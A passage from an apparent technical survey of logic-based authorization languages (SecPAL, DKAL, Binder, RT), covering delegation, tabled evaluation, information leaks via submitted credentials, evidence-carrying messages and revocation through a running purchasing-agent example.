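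These checks replace the restrictions that RT and Cassandra placed on the constraints themselves. SecPAL's conditions ensure that every variable has a value before the evaluator tests the constraint, so SecPAL can accept any constraint that a program can check in polynomial time given those values. The company could give each agent its own limit by recording facts such as `Pay says Helper7 has limit 4000` and adding `x has limit l, a <= l` to assertion (5). Li and Mitchell's tractable class excluded comparisons between two variables, such as `a <= l`.

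In return, a policy author can't write one fact that covers a range. `Pay says Lead1 can pay a if a < 5000` is unsafe because no condition supplies a value for `a`. The comparison has to go where the amount is already known, either in a rule such as (5) or in the query the service submits. Becker and colleagues handle folders the same way. The policy grants Alice access to a folder, and the query checks whether the requested file is inside it.

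### Translation and evaluation

An evaluator translates the assertions into Datalog with constraints. The issuer and the flag become the first two arguments of each predicate. Assertion (3) produces two main rules, in which `may_appoint` abbreviates "can say0 ... is a purchasing agent" and `inf` stands for ∞:

```
may_appoint(pay, K, X, Y) :- lead(pay, K, X).
agent(pay, inf, Y) :- agent(X, 0, Y), may_appoint(pay, inf, X, Y).
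```

The first rule translates the assertion itself, and the second applies the `can say` rule to it. Nested assertions need one more rule for each additional `can say`. The translation also adds a rule for `can act as` to each of these:

```
agent(pay, inf, Z) :- act_as(pay, inf, Z, Y), agent(pay, inf, Y).
```

The rule for `may_appoint` violates Datalog's ordinary safety condition because `Y` appears only in its head. This is harmless because the next rule's conditions are checked in order. The evaluator first finds a signed appointment, which supplies both `X` and `Y`, and only then checks whether Pay accepts appointments from `X`. The same order ensures that the variables in a constraint on a delegated right have values before the constraint is checked.

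Credentials change with each request, so computing every consequence bottom-up would waste work. Becker and colleagues search backward from the query, as Prolog does, but Prolog's method can loop even on a common policy. For example, a file server may let users share whatever they can access:

```
Admin says x can say∞ y can access r if x can access r
```

The translation includes this rule:

```
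access(admin, inf, Y, R) :-
    access(X, inf, Y, R), may_share(admin, inf, X, Y, R).
```

To decide whether Bob can access file `f`, Prolog first searches for any principal `X` that grants him access. Admin is a possible value of `X`, so Prolog applies the same rule and starts the same search again, which can continue forever. Exploring all branches in parallel does not help, because the search tree is infinite.

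Tabled evaluation records each question and its answers in a table. When a question comes up again, the evaluator suspends that branch and looks for answers elsewhere. If Alice has signed a statement that gives Bob access, the evaluator enters her name in the table and resumes every branch waiting for such an answer. It then checks whether Admin lets Alice share the file.

As in plain Datalog, evaluation must end because only finitely many questions and answers are possible. Functions such as `currentTime()` occur only in constraints, so they cannot add new constants to facts. Becker and colleagues proved that evaluation takes at most 4*C*^(*M*+*V*)*N* steps, where *C* is the number of constants and *N* the number of Datalog rules and facts. *M* is the largest number of variables in any rule's head, and *V* is the largest number in any rule's body. As in Binder, the bound is polynomial only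 while the rules stay fixed.

The table also records the rule and earlier answers that produced each new answer. Software can convert this record into a proof that uses SecPAL's three deduction rules and store the proof for auditors.

### Common policies

Becker and colleagues tested the language's range by writing policies that other languages had introduced special features for. Role hierarchies need only `can act as`, with roles treated as principals:

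```
NHS says FoundationTrainee can read /docs/
NHS says SpecialistTrainee can act as FoundationTrainee
NHS says SeniorMedPractitioner can act as SpecialistTrainee
NHS says Alice can act as SeniorMedPractitioner
```

Alice can read the documents because `can act as` carries over from one role to the next. It also transfers any `can say` permission, so a program that can act as Lead1 in Pay's policy could appoint helpers. In RTD, a program that borrows a role does not gain the power to define roles.

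Attribute-based delegation works much as it did for EOrg in RT. A shop gives students a discount on Fridays and relies on a board of education to identify universities:

```
Shop says x is entitled to discount if
  x is a student till d, currentTime() <= d, currentDay() = Friday
Shop says u can say∞ x is a student till d if u is a university
Shop says BoardOfEducation can say∞ u is a university
```

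If a shop uses `can say∞` to trust a university to certify students, the university may delegate that task to its departments. The shop would use `can say0` to require certification from the university itself.

A policy author can also control who takes part in a chain without limiting its length. In an example adapted from Becker and colleagues, Alice trusts Bob to identify her friends and lets recruiters bring in others, but only people with an email address at one company:

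```
Alice says Bob is a recruiter
Alice says r can say0 p is a friend if r is a recruiter
Alice says r can say0 p is a recruiter if
  r is a recruiter, p has email e, e matches *@fabrikam.com
```

Alice deliberately uses the same mechanism that the administrator used by mistake in the purchasing policy. She issues a new permission for every recruit, so the chain can grow, but each recruit must pass her test.

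Constraints can narrow a right at each step of delegation. A file server accepts access tickets from a token service if the tickets last at most eight hours. The token service lets a second service issue tickets if they start no earlier than 1 January 2007. The file server then applies both conditions to the second service's tickets.

A service enforces separation of duty through the query it runs. A bank requires one manager to initiate a payment and a different one to authorize it. When a manager tries to authorize a payment, the query checks that the requester is a manager, that some `x` has initiated the payment, and that `x` is not the requester. SecPAL assertions cannot change state, so the bank's software must record who initiated the payment. The 2006 version of the query checked only that the requester had not initiated the payment, which is also true when nobody has initiated it.

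Becker and colleagues reported that SecPAL could express the entire health records policy written for Cassandra if queries could count and aggregate results. SecPAL already allows negation in queries, but not in assertions.

### The grid prototype

Microsoft built a prototype while the formal definition was still changing. *A Unified Approach to Trust, Delegation, and Authorization in Large-Scale Grids* (Dillaway, 2006) describes the prototype's main test case. Bob keeps data in a university's file repository and wants to run a job at a computing center. The job needs access to his folder for a few days, but Bob cannot name the job in a credential because its key does not exist yet and he does not know which machine will run it.

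Delegation through the center's scheduler solves this:

1. The repository's policy lets users delegate rights they hold to an identified job for less than five days.
2. Bob signs a statement that the scheduler can say which principal may read, write and list his folder, with the same time limit.
3. A computing cluster accepts the job and creates a key pair for it. The center certifies the name of the application and the machine.
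4. The scheduler signs a statement giving those rights to the job's key.
5. The job presents these credentials and Bob's identity token to the repository, which derives the permission.

The job cannot access Bob's other files or delete anything in the folder, although Bob can. The repository accepts only principals that the center has certified as jobs, which limits the damage if an attacker compromises part of the system. This version used unlimited `can say`, so the scheduler could have passed its authority to another program. A nested `can say0` would have made the scheduler the only permitted intermediary.

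The organizations also limited which claims they accepted from each other. The computing center accepted users' email addresses, groups and roles from the organization that managed them, but the group and role names had to begin with `ResGrid/`. Dillaway contrasted this with the common practice of trusting a certificate authority completely.

Becker and colleagues said that experimental use led to many design improvements, but did not list them. Dillaway described one simplification. The prototype attached validity dates to rights and attributes, but the designers decided that `can say` facts did not need them, which made the semantics and safety conditions much simpler. The prototype also treated actions such as `read` and `write` as values that a variable could stand for, so one rule could cover the delegation of every action. Binder would need a separate rule for each predicate.

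Performance figures come from a separate project at the University of Virginia. Humphrey, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Fine-Grained Access Control for GridFTP using SecPAL*, added SecPAL to a server for GridFTP, a file transfer protocol for grids. They compared it with a plain list that maps users to accounts and with a system that queries a separate directory server. The connection times are averages over 500 trials, and the transfer times are averages over 100:

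| Measurement | Account list | Directory server | SecPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the server | 653 ms | 893 ms | 712 ms |
| Transferring a 10 MB file | 2.505 s | not given | 2.61 s |
| Transferring a 100 MB file | 10.73 s | not given | 10.84 s |

Setting up the encrypted connection took about 650 ms under every system. SecPAL authorization took about 50 ms, of which the engine used less than 12 ms. Most of the rest went to creating tokens and fetching attributes, credentials and policies. The existing GridFTP clients could not send SecPAL credentials, so Humphrey and colleagues had to build a service that stored them for each user.

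The test policy had only two rules: anyone with a university email address could use the server, and faculty members could write files. These measurements suggest that SecPAL adds little delay to a small policy on a local network, but they don't show how the engine would perform with hundreds of rules or long delegation chains, where tabled evaluation requires far more computation.

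## DKAL, 2008 to 2013

SecPAL's deduction rules assume that one engine holds every assertion and does all the reasoning. Yuri Gurevich and Itay Neeman saw that this could expose secrets. In the fall of 2006, when SecPAL appeared and Neeman was visiting Microsoft Research, they began designing the Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language (DKAL). In DKAL, each principal works out its own knowledge and addresses its statements to named recipients.

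### A leak through submitted credentials

Gurevich and Neeman, in *DKAL*, illustrated the danger with an intelligence agency. Bob, the receptionist, may not ask who the secret agents are, but he decides who can use visitor parking spot 97. In SecPAL, the relevant assertions are:

```
(1) SpecialOperations says JohnDoe is a secret agent
(2) Bob says SpecialOperations can say∞ x is a secret agent
(3) Bob says x can park in spot 97 if x is a secret agent
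```

From (1) and (2), the engine derives `Bob says JohnDoe is a secret agent`, and (3) then gives John Doe the parking spot. When Bob asks who can park there, he gets a list of secret agents. Every deduction is correct, but the leak occurs because the engine tests Bob's condition against statements he is not allowed to read, and its answer shows him who meets it.

In a longer report, Gurevich and Neeman (2008), in *Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language*, noted a similar risk in Binder, Delegation Logic and RT. Suppose the finance office has confidentially told the Binder version of the payment service that it is investigating a supplier. Dora, who owns invoice `inv_88`, can sign this rule:

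```
approved(inv_88) :- finance says investigated(supplier_9).
```

Dora's approval now depends on the secret, so she can learn it by watching whether a helper's payment request succeeds. The SecPAL policy from the previous section happens to block this probe because it accepts approvals through `can say0`, so Dora's approval cannot depend on what the finance office said. The probe would work if the policy used `can say∞` instead.

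Gurevich and Neeman considered defenses that would not change the language. A service could refuse conditional credentials from outsiders, as Cassandra does, but they found this too restrictive. It could screen out dangerous conditions case by case, but that would make the system's security hard to reason about. It could also store confidential facts separately, but some decisions need both confidential and ordinary facts.

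### What an attacker can infer

Becker began a formal study of these leaks in *Information Flow in Credential Systems* (2010). An extended version, *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems* (2012), points out that one successful probe does not by itself prove the fact being probed. In Becker's variant of the parking example, a service gives permits to people who consent to its rules. Alice submits a consent that holds only if Bob is a secret agent, along with a statement that she trusts the service on whether he is.

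If Alice gets the permit, Bob may be an agent, or the service's policy may already contain a statement by Alice that he is. To find out which, she repeats the request without the statement accepting the service's word. If the second request fails, the first must have succeeded because the service itself counts Bob as an agent.

Becker defined such inferences in terms of which policies an attacker can tell apart. A probe consists of some submitted credentials and one query. Two policies are observationally equivalent for an attacker if the parts the attacker may read are identical and both policies give the same answer to every probe available to the attacker. A fact is detectable if it holds in every policy equivalent to the real one. Otherwise it is opaque, meaning the attacker cannot rule out a policy in which it is false.

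An older and stricter requirement, non-interference, requires that secrets not affect any answer the attacker can obtain. This would rule out many reasonable policies. For example, a clinic may let patients read an entry in their records unless it contains confidential information about someone else. A refusal then depends on a secret, but the patient might not learn the secret, because the clinic could have other reasons to refuse. Opacity lets an administrator check whether an attacker could learn the particular fact that needs protection.

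Becker's inference system can prove that a Datalog policy leaks a fact, but failing to find a leak does not prove that the fact is safe. *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems* (Becker and Koleini, 2011) presented the first complete procedure for deciding whether an attacker with a given set of probes can learn a confidential fact. The procedure covers only the probes in that set, so an administrator has to anticipate which credentials an attacker could obtain.

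### Separate knowledge and addressed statements

DKAL distinguishes what a principal says from what another principal knows. As in Binder, if Dora tells Lead1 that an invoice is approved, Lead1 knows only that Dora said so unless it trusts her on that matter. Gurevich and Neeman called a piece of information an infon and wrote `p tdOn x` for "p is trusted on x". As in SecPAL, a subscript 0 marks trust that the recipient may not delegate.

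An online store called Chux shows how this protects a secret. Its accounts department rates customers by how reliably they pay. Customers with a perfect rating can download an article as soon as they authorize payment, before the money arrives. Chux does not want customers to see the ratings:

```
Accounts: (Alice has pay rating perfect) to Chux
Chux:     Accounts tdOn (a has pay rating r)
Chux:     a tdOn0 (a authorized k to Chux for s)
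Chux:     (a can download s) to a ←
            a authorized k to Chux for s,
            a has pay rating perfect, price(s) = k
```

When Alice authorizes the right amount, Chux tells her that she can download the article. She could try Bob's trick by declaring that she trusts Accounts on pay ratings, but she would learn nothing because Accounts never sent her a rating. The conditions in an assertion depend only on what the principal making it knows. Alice may still guess her rating if she notices that other customers have to wait for their payments to arrive.

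Addresses can also limit liability. Suppose an agency issues David a document allowing wine shops in one state to sell to him. If a shop in another state relies on it and breaks that state's law, the agency can point out that it addressed the document only to shops in the first state.

Becker observed that DKAL keeps attackers from probing a recipient's knowledge by having the sender check all conditions before sending a message. As a result, a DKAL principal can send facts, quotations and statements of trust, but not a rule with conditions for the recipient to check. BigCo HR therefore could not send its membership rules to a service and then go offline, as it could in Binder.

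### Quoting an approval

Once principals keep separate knowledge, they need a way to report what others told them. SecPAL has no such nested quotation. Blass, Gurevich and colleagues argue in *Evidential Authorization* that SecPAL does not need it, because its engine receives each signed statement directly. They give an example that does need it, in which a committee's members vote secretly from different places and the secretary has to report that two of them said yes.

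In DKAL, quotation also keeps a policy in one place. Chux gives a discount to employees of a company called Fabricam. It uses a server, Crypto, to check signatures. Crypto reports `Fabricam said Chris is an employee of Fabricam`. Chux decides whether to believe Fabricam and what discount to give, so it can change those rules without changing Crypto.

The purchasing example can use quotation in the same way. Dora approves the invoice in a message to the lead agent, which reports this to the payment service:

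```
(1) Dora:  (inv_88 is approved) to Lead1
(2) Lead1: (p said i is approved) to Pay ← p said i is approved
(3) Pay:   Lead1 tdOn (p said i is approved)
(4) Pay:   p tdOn (i is approved) ← p owns i
(5) Pay:   Dora owns inv_88
```

| Step | Conclusion | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead1 knows `Dora said inv_88 is approved` | (1) |
| 2 | Pay knows `Lead1 said Dora said inv_88 is approved` | (2) and step 1 |
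| 3 | Pay knows `Dora said inv_88 is approved` | (3) and step 2 |
| 4 | Pay knows `inv_88 is approved` | (4), (5) and step 3 |

After step 2, the payment service has only the agent's report of an approval. It needs assertion (3), which makes the agent a trusted reporter, to conclude that the owner approved. It then needs assertion (4), which makes the owner a trusted approver of invoices, to treat the invoice as approved. If Lead1 tells Pay only that `inv_88` is approved, Pay cannot derive the approval, because Lead1 does not own the invoice.

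Assertion (3) is still risky because Lead1 can claim that Dora approved another of her invoices when she did not, and Pay will believe it. This is true even if the claim came from text that an outsider planted. As in RTD, the record of who made the claim helps an auditor only after the payment.

Non-delegable trust would make assertion (2) useless. A statement with subscript 0 can depend only on what its speaker asserts independently, but Lead1's report depends on what Dora told it. Lead1 would have to check each approval outside the language and then assert a separate report for it, as Crypto does with signatures.

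### Functions without endless derivations

`said` is a function that turns one infon into another, so it can be nested to any depth. Binder allowed only one prefix because unlimited nesting would prevent its translation into Datalog. Gurevich and Neeman instead based DKAL on existential fixed-point logic, which removes "for all" from first-order logic and adds recursive definitions. An evaluator computes these definitions to a fixed point, as in Datalog.

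Each program runs over a substrate, a given structure of values with computable functions and relations, such as dates, prices and arithmetic. Unlike Datalog rules, its rules can apply functions in their heads. In an example from the DKAL paper, with the relation renamed `before`, three rules order the nodes on each level of an infinite binary tree from left to right:

```
before(left(X), right(X)).
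before(right(X), left(Y)) :- before(X, Y).
before(X, Z) :- before(X, Y), before(Y, Z).
```

An evaluator could never list this relation in full, so DKAL imposes a safety condition. An assertion may use a value only if the assertion's owner knows that the value exists, and the owner knows this only if it knows an infon that mentions the value. In the purchasing example, Lead1's message mentions Dora and `inv_88`, so the variables in assertion (3) can stand for them.

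The condition also covers values that a rule would compute in its head. Take these assertions:

```
Pay: 1 is valid
Pay: n+1 is valid ← n is valid
```

Without the safety condition, these assertions would produce an endless series of numbers. In DKAL, the second assertion derives `2 is valid` only if Pay already knows that 2 exists, and nothing mentions 2. SecPAL's safety conditions concern an assertion's syntax, but DKAL's condition is semantic because it depends on what the owner knows.

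DKAL's built-in rules can still combine infons into longer ones. These rules define an order in which `x ≤ y` means that `y` contains at least the information in `x`. A plus sign joins two infons:

```
x ≤ p said x + p tdOn x
p said x ≤ p said y   if x ≤ y
p tdOn (q tdOn x) ≤ p tdOn x + q exists
```

The first rule lets a principal accept a statement from someone it trusts. The second applies the order inside quotations, however deeply nested. If Lead1 reports that Dora approved an invoice and that its amount is 3,200, Pay also knows that Lead1 reported the approval. The third rule lets a trusted principal delegate that trust to another principal. Whether one infon contains another is undecidable in general, so the rules only approximate containment.

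Gurevich and Neeman proved that only finitely many infons matter to any one query, so evaluation terminates. The running time is polynomial in *n*^(*δ*+1+*w*), where *n* is the combined length of the policy and the query, *δ* is the greatest depth of quotation and *w* is the largest number of variables in an assertion or query. For fixed *δ* and *w*, the time is therefore polynomial in *n*. The bound counts each calculation in the substrate as one step.

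Gurevich and Neeman also translated SecPAL into a version of DKAL in which all knowledge is public. Every SecPAL conclusion carries over, but the translated policy can permit more because DKAL's delegation rule is stronger. They considered this an advantage, since more justified requests succeed. A company that translated an existing policy would still need to check for permissions it had not intended.

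### Conditions for the recipient to check

*DKAL 2* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2009) restored the conditional messages that the first version excluded. A sender can attach a proviso to a statement, and the recipient learns that the statement holds if the proviso does. The paper's example is a will in which parents leave money to their son provided he gets a college degree. The executors, not the parents, must check the condition.

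This change also simplified the rules for trust. Once infons can contain implications, "p is trusted on saying x" means `(p said x) → x`. Gurevich and Neeman could then prove the properties of trust that DKAL had postulated. They also introduced `implied`, a weaker form of `said` that covers statements with provisos. A principal that requires `said` therefore rejects such statements.

Conditional messages bring back the risk of probing. The recipient controls this risk with filters, which are patterns that incoming messages must match. Becker showed how an attacker can get past them. For example, a service sends "ok" to anyone it knows can read a file. The service lets Bob decide who can read the file, and Bob delegates this decision to Charlie, who delegates it to Doris. The service does not know the chain in advance, so its filter has to let anyone send a message that makes one person's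 access depend on another's word.

Doris, who has not yet received an "ok", then sends a message meaning "Doris can read the file if Yves implied that Doris can read it". If the service answers "ok", and she can tell the answer is to her message, she learns that Yves told the service she could read the file, which Yves may not have wanted her to know.

Becker anticipated the objection that this scenario is unusual for DKAL, and replied that DKAL's designers had not defined which scenarios were safe. The attack works in most situations where a recipient cannot foresee the provisos it will receive. Filters also make the wrong party responsible for protection, because Yves's secret depends on how carefully the service writes its filters. Becker instead proposed adding to SecPAL a `can listen to` operator that lets the issuer of a credential control who may use it.

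### Primal infon logic

The logic of DKAL 2 extends intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "if *a*, then *b*" must show how to get from *a* to *b*. Deciding whether one infon follows from others is PSPACE-complete, even without variables. But Gurevich and Neeman found these problems consistently easy in practice and looked for a smaller logic that would explain why.

Primal infon logic weakens one rule. In intuitionistic logic, a principal can establish `a → b` by assuming `a` and deriving `b`. In primal logic, it must already know `b`. Suppose the payment service knows these two infons:

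```
inv_88 is approved → inv_88 is payable
inv_88 is payable → inv_88 is scheduled
```

A principal that knows "if approved, then payable" and "if payable, then scheduled" cannot combine them into "if approved, then scheduled". But if it learns that the invoice is approved, it can derive that the invoice is payable and then that the invoice is scheduled. The weak rule, which derives `a → b` only when `b` is already known, therefore rarely matters for a single decision. It is useful when a principal that knows `b` wants to tell someone only `a → b`.

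For any fixed limit on quotation depth, an algorithm can decide in linear time which queries follow from a set of infons without variables. A depth of two is enough to translate SecPAL. The linear bound does not extend to SecPAL policies with variables, because an evaluator may need many copies of each rule to cover all the constants. *An Introduction to DKAL* (Blass, de Caso and Gurevich, 2012) gives an exponential worst case for primal logic with variables, but reports that the logic is efficient in practice. It also shows that Datalog is essentially a fragment of this logic.

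The 2012 version lets principals learn and forget infons, but the weak rule can undo a deletion. Suppose the payment service knows "Helper7 is an agent" and "inv_88 is approved". It can derive "if inv_88 is approved, then Helper7 is an agent", and a rule may cause it to store this conclusion. If it later forgets that Helper7 is an agent, it can derive that fact again from the two remaining infons. Blass and colleagues considered also deleting whatever a principal had learned from a forgotten infon. But a principal may have several ways to derive the same conclusion, so the deletions would depend on which derivation it had recorded.

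### Statements with evidence

Evidential DKAL, which Blass and colleagues introduced before the 2012 version, requires evidence with every message. Dora's signature is evidence for `Dora said inv_88 is approved`, but not for `inv_88 is approved`. The evidence for any other infon is a proof that starts from signed statements. The recipient checks the signatures and each step of the proof.

In the purchasing exchange, Lead1 can now forward Dora's signed statement. The payment service checks her signature to confirm that she approved the invoice, so it no longer needs assertion (3), and Lead1 cannot invent an approval. Binder provided the same protection by forwarding original certificates. Lead1 can still withhold an approval or forward an old one that Dora has since reconsidered.

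Blass and colleagues worked through a larger example from a clinical drug trial. A research organization hires hospitals, which assign patients to physicians, and a key manager gives out the keys that unlock patient records. Suppose a physician asks for the record of patient 10 and sends this evidence:

1. The research organization signed that, for patients 1 to 50, it accepts the hospital's decisions about who may read a record.
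2. The hospital signed that this physician may read the records of patients 1 to 20.
3. The number 10 lies in both ranges.

The physician also includes the proof that connects these items. The key manager needs to know only who organizes each trial and which rights have been revoked. It does not store lists of hospitals, physicians or patient assignments, so a bribed technician or a court order would reveal less. Its work is also easier to spread over many machines.

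Some recipients should not demand such evidence. Blass and colleagues pointed out that an emergency service cannot require callers to sign accident reports, so it needs rules for judging how credible a report is. They left those rules to future work.

### Protocols as executable specifications

A trust management engine answers queries, but a programmer still has to write the code that sends messages in the right order. Jeannin, de Caso and colleagues designed DKAL* to put the authorization policy and the message order in one specification. Their DKAL* paper uses an online purchase as its main example. The customer asks to buy an item, the retailer requests payment, and the customer forwards the retailer's signed request to a payment provider along with an authorization. The provider pays only if the request and the authorization have the same order number and amount. It then sends the retailer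 a signed certificate of payment, and the retailer confirms the order.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote an interpreter in a dialect of ML designed for program verification. They proved that it performs only actions that the specification allows, but not that it performs all of them. While verifying it, they found several bugs in the earlier formulation of DKAL, including a serious one in the treatment of variables. Their eight test specifications ranged from 10 to 86 lines, and the clinical trial was the longest.

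The proof does not show that a protocol is secure, and the published retail rules contain a gap. The provider addresses the certificate to a retailer, but the signed statement names only the customer, order number and amount. A dishonest customer could set up a second shop, have it request payment under the same order number and amount, and pay that shop. The shop could then forward the certificate to the original retailer, whose rules would accept it and confirm the unpaid order. Adding the retailer's name to the signed statement would close the gap.

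### Implementation and use

The first version's query algorithm ran in Prolog. A later implementation, available on Microsoft's CodePlex site, used primal infon logic and an SQL database engine. In 2012, this implementation still had no way to resolve conflicting writes to shared data, and a principal halted if its rules produced inconsistent changes to its knowledge or policy.

In *Operational Semantics for DKAL*, Gurevich and Roy (2008) revised the language after what they called its first practical application. According to the DKAL 2 report, Microsoft had successfully tried the first version, and Blass and colleagues credited a Microsoft architect, Roy DSouza, with pioneering its use in scenarios that linked several cloud services. These accounts document trials, but none identifies a product or service that relied on DKAL in production. Blass and colleagues wrote that it was time for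 logic-based authorization to move from academic labs to industry.

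## Negation, revocation and state

In most of the languages described so far, a new statement can only add permissions. The purchasing company also needs a way to end permissions. The finance office may want to blacklist a helper that misbehaves, the lead agent may want to withdraw an appointment, and the payment service should not pay the same invoice twice.

### The withholding argument

A requester usually chooses which of its credentials to submit. Under a monotonic policy, anything that follows from some of the requester's credentials also follows from all of them, so the requester cannot gain access by withholding one. For this reason, DeTreville considered monotonicity appropriate for distributed systems.

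The argument fails once a rule tests for the absence of a statement. Suppose the payment service allows purchasing agents to pay unless they are blacklisted:

```
(1) blacklisted(A) :- finance says blacklisted(A).
(2) can_pay(A) :- finance says agent(A), not blacklisted(A).
(3) finance says agent(helper_7).
(4) finance says blacklisted(helper_7).
```

Lines (1) and (2) are the service's policy. Lines (3) and (4) are certificates that the finance office gave Helper7, which must send its certificates with each request.

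| Helper7 submits | The service derives | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (3) and (4) | `blacklisted(helper_7)` | refuse |
| only (3) | `can_pay(helper_7)` | permit |

Helper7 has forged nothing, and the service has evaluated its rules correctly. The negation is also stratified, but this does not give the service a fact that someone has withheld.

Blaze and colleagues proposed handling revocation with fresh certificates, which would avoid this problem because Helper7 would lose access if it withheld one. However, the finance office would have to keep issuing them to every agent.

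### Denials without the word "not"

A policy author can express the blacklist in plain Datalog:

```
deny(A) :- finance says blacklisted(A).
```

Suppose the service permits every request for which it cannot derive `deny`. No rule contains "not", and adding statements can only produce more denials, but each new denial removes a permission. The negation has moved from the rules into the program that enforces them, and Helper7 can still get paid access by withholding certificate (4).

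This default-allow policy is also weaker than rule (2) because it gives access to strangers with no certificates. A blacklisted agent can therefore return with a new key that is not on any list. Under rule (2), the new key would also need an agent certificate from the finance office.

Requiring a permission and letting denials override it keeps strangers out, but it does not stop a requester from withholding a denial. *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) gives an example in which a clinician may read a patient's record if the two have a legitimate relationship and the patient has not denied access. This works because the record system stores the denials itself, so the clinician cannot hide one. The forbid rules in Amazon's Cedar and deny rules on AI agents' tool calls also depend on the evaluator having the relevant facts.

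### Binder's approaches to revocation

Revocation works like a blacklist, since a certificate is valid unless someone has revoked it. DeTreville studied three extensions that would add revocation to Binder.

One way to handle revocation was to make statements short-lived. Each statement has a validity interval, which also limits the conclusions drawn from it. If Lead1's appointment of Helper7 is valid from 9:00 to 10:00, Helper7's permission to pay ends at 10:00 even if every other statement in the proof is valid all day. Lead1 revokes the appointment by not renewing it. Helper7 cannot hide the expiry time because the certificate Helper7 needs includes it. However, Helper7 keeps its rights until then, and shorter intervals require more signatures. If certificates lasted five minutes, Lead1 would have to sign 96 certificates per helper in an eight-hour day.

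Another approach was to let the recipient require fresh statements. If a rule depends on `fresh P(X, Y)` instead of `P(X, Y)`, the service needs a new derivation of the statement each time it uses the rule, and may have to contact the principals that signed the old certificates. A more general version would let the recipient set how fresh a certificate must be for each use. The payment service could then accept an hour-old appointment for a small invoice but ask Lead1 again for a large one, which would have to wait if Lead1 were offline.

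DeTreville also considered letting Binder rules refer to shared state. A statement could have a flag that turns false when someone revokes the statement, and a rule could test the flag, perhaps with a freshness requirement. He called support for state "problematical" but thought Binder might also need it to imitate digital-rights languages. Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* later included such tests in a logic called BL, which relies on external procedures to check system state. Their case study covers policies for sharing sensitive information among U.S. intelligence agencies.

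### Negation in SecPAL queries

Becker and colleagues excluded negation from SecPAL assertions but allowed it in the queries that a service runs against them. A table in the service's local policy maps each type of request to a query. The blacklist could become:

```
canPay(x, i):
  Pay says x can pay i,
  not(Pay says x is blacklisted)
```

Every variable in a negated part must have a value before the evaluator reaches that part, so the evaluator only tests whether one specific statement is derivable. No assertion can depend on the failure of another, which rules out the circular definitions that make unrestricted negation ambiguous.

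Whether this also prevents withholding depends on the source of the facts. In SecPAL's separation-of-duty example, the bank's own software records who initiated a payment, and the requester cannot remove that record. But suppose the payment service learns about blacklisted agents through this assertion:

```
Pay says Finance can say0 x is blacklisted
```

If the service receives the finance office's statement only in credentials that the requester submits, Helper7 can hide it, as in the Datalog program. Becker and colleagues also showed how a query can let prohibitions override permissions, but advised using them sparingly because prohibitions make policies harder to understand.

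SecPAL can also express expiry dates. The issuer can make a statement conditional on the current time, or include a date and let each recipient decide what to accept. Becker and colleagues illustrated the second option with a student discount that requires a credential to expire within the next year. They described this as a recency requirement, but it limits how long the credential has left, not how old it is. Testing its age would require the date of issue. A student credential issued for three years would fail their test for the first two years and pass in the last.

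For earlier withdrawal, SecPAL has revocation assertions. Every assertion has an identifier, and its issuer can revoke it from a given time onward. If Lead1's appointment of Helper7 has the identifier `a7`, Lead1 can sign:

```
Lead1 says Lead1 revokes a7 if currentTime() > 31/7/2007
```

Before each query, the service removes all assertions that their issuers have revoked. An issuer can also use `can say` to let someone else, such as a security office, revoke its assertions.

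Nobody can revoke a revocation within the language. If they could, two revocations might cancel each other, which would bring back the ambiguity of circular negation. Becker and colleagues knew of formal solutions but thought users would find them too complicated. Lead1 can still reverse its decision by signing a new appointment with a new identifier.

The definition takes the set of revocations as given and does not explain how they reach the service. An assertion stays in force unless the service has a revocation for it. If Helper7 delivers Lead1's certificates, it will deliver `a7` and leave out the revocation.

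### RT with negation

Czenko, Tran and colleagues argued in *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications* that online communities need negation to make joint decisions. In their example, coordinators admit a new coordinator only if they all agree, which means that none of them objects. RT cannot express this condition without naming every coordinator in the policy.

Their extension adds one form of credential to RT0. `A.r ← B.s ⊖ C.t` adds to A.r every member of B.s that is not a member of C.t. Alice, one of the coordinators, can use this policy, with some role names shortened:

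```
Alice.allCoord   ← Alice
Alice.allCoord   ← Alice.allCoord.coord
Alice.candidates ← Alice.allCoord.agree
Alice.objections ← Alice.allCoord.disagree
Alice.add        ← Alice.candidates ⊖ Alice.objections
```

Alice knows Bob, and Bob knows Carol, so the first two credentials find all three coordinators. Alice has approved D and blacklisted E, while Bob and Carol have blacklisted F. D can join because nobody has blacklisted it. F could not join even if Alice approved it.

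Since each coordinator writes their own policy, nobody can ensure that the combined policy is stratified. Two principals might create this circle:

```
B.r ← D
A.r ← B.r ⊖ C.r
C.r ← B.r ⊖ A.r
```

D belongs to A.r only if it does not belong to C.r, and belongs to C.r only if it does not belong to A.r. Czenko and colleagues use the well-founded semantics, an interpretation of logic programs that gives a statement the value "undefined" when the rules make it neither true nor false. D's membership in both roles is undefined, and the service treats D as a member of neither, so an unresolved exclusion never grants access. Circular credentials without negation don't cause this problem. If `A.r ← B.r` and `B.r ← A.r` are the only credentials for those roles, both roles are empty.

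To find the credentials, the search algorithm first lists everyone who might belong to each role, ignoring all exclusions. It then checks the exclusions only for those candidates.

This search works only if every issuer stores, or can find, all the credentials that define its roles. To learn whether F is on Bob's blacklist, Alice's software must ask Bob, who has the complete list. RT's original storage scheme allowed members to keep their own credentials for some roles. If a blacklist were stored that way, F could hide its entry by withholding the credential.

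Even with issuer storage, Bob may be offline, or his reply may get lost. Czenko and colleagues acknowledged that a missing credential then proves nothing, and suggested asking Bob for an explicit statement that F is not on his blacklist. They left the exact conditions for safe use to future work, and their prototype avoided the problem by storing all credentials centrally. With central storage, evaluating a policy with 50 coordinators took 0.07 and 0.19 seconds on two engines that compute every role, and almost no time on a third that searches only for the answer to the query.

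Other languages let principals sign negative statements directly. In the trust language TPL, a principal can issue a certificate that recommends against trusting someone, and the policy has to resolve conflicts with favorable certificates. Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum also worked on a nonmonotonic version of Delegation Logic, which adds negation and priorities between conflicting rules. Priorities help when the service has both a permission and a denial, but not when the requester withholds the denial.

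### Rights that are used up

In every version of the purchasing policy so far, Helper7 still has permission to pay invoice `inv_88` after paying it. Evaluating a Datalog program doesn't change its facts, so the same request gets the same answer. The application could record the payment by adding `paid(inv_88)`, but in a monotonic policy adding a fact cannot remove a permission. To allow an invoice to be paid only once, or an order to be refunded only once, the system must update the stored facts. It can either delete a fact the permission depends on, or add a fact such as `paid(inv_88)` and use a rule that grants permission only if that fact is absent.

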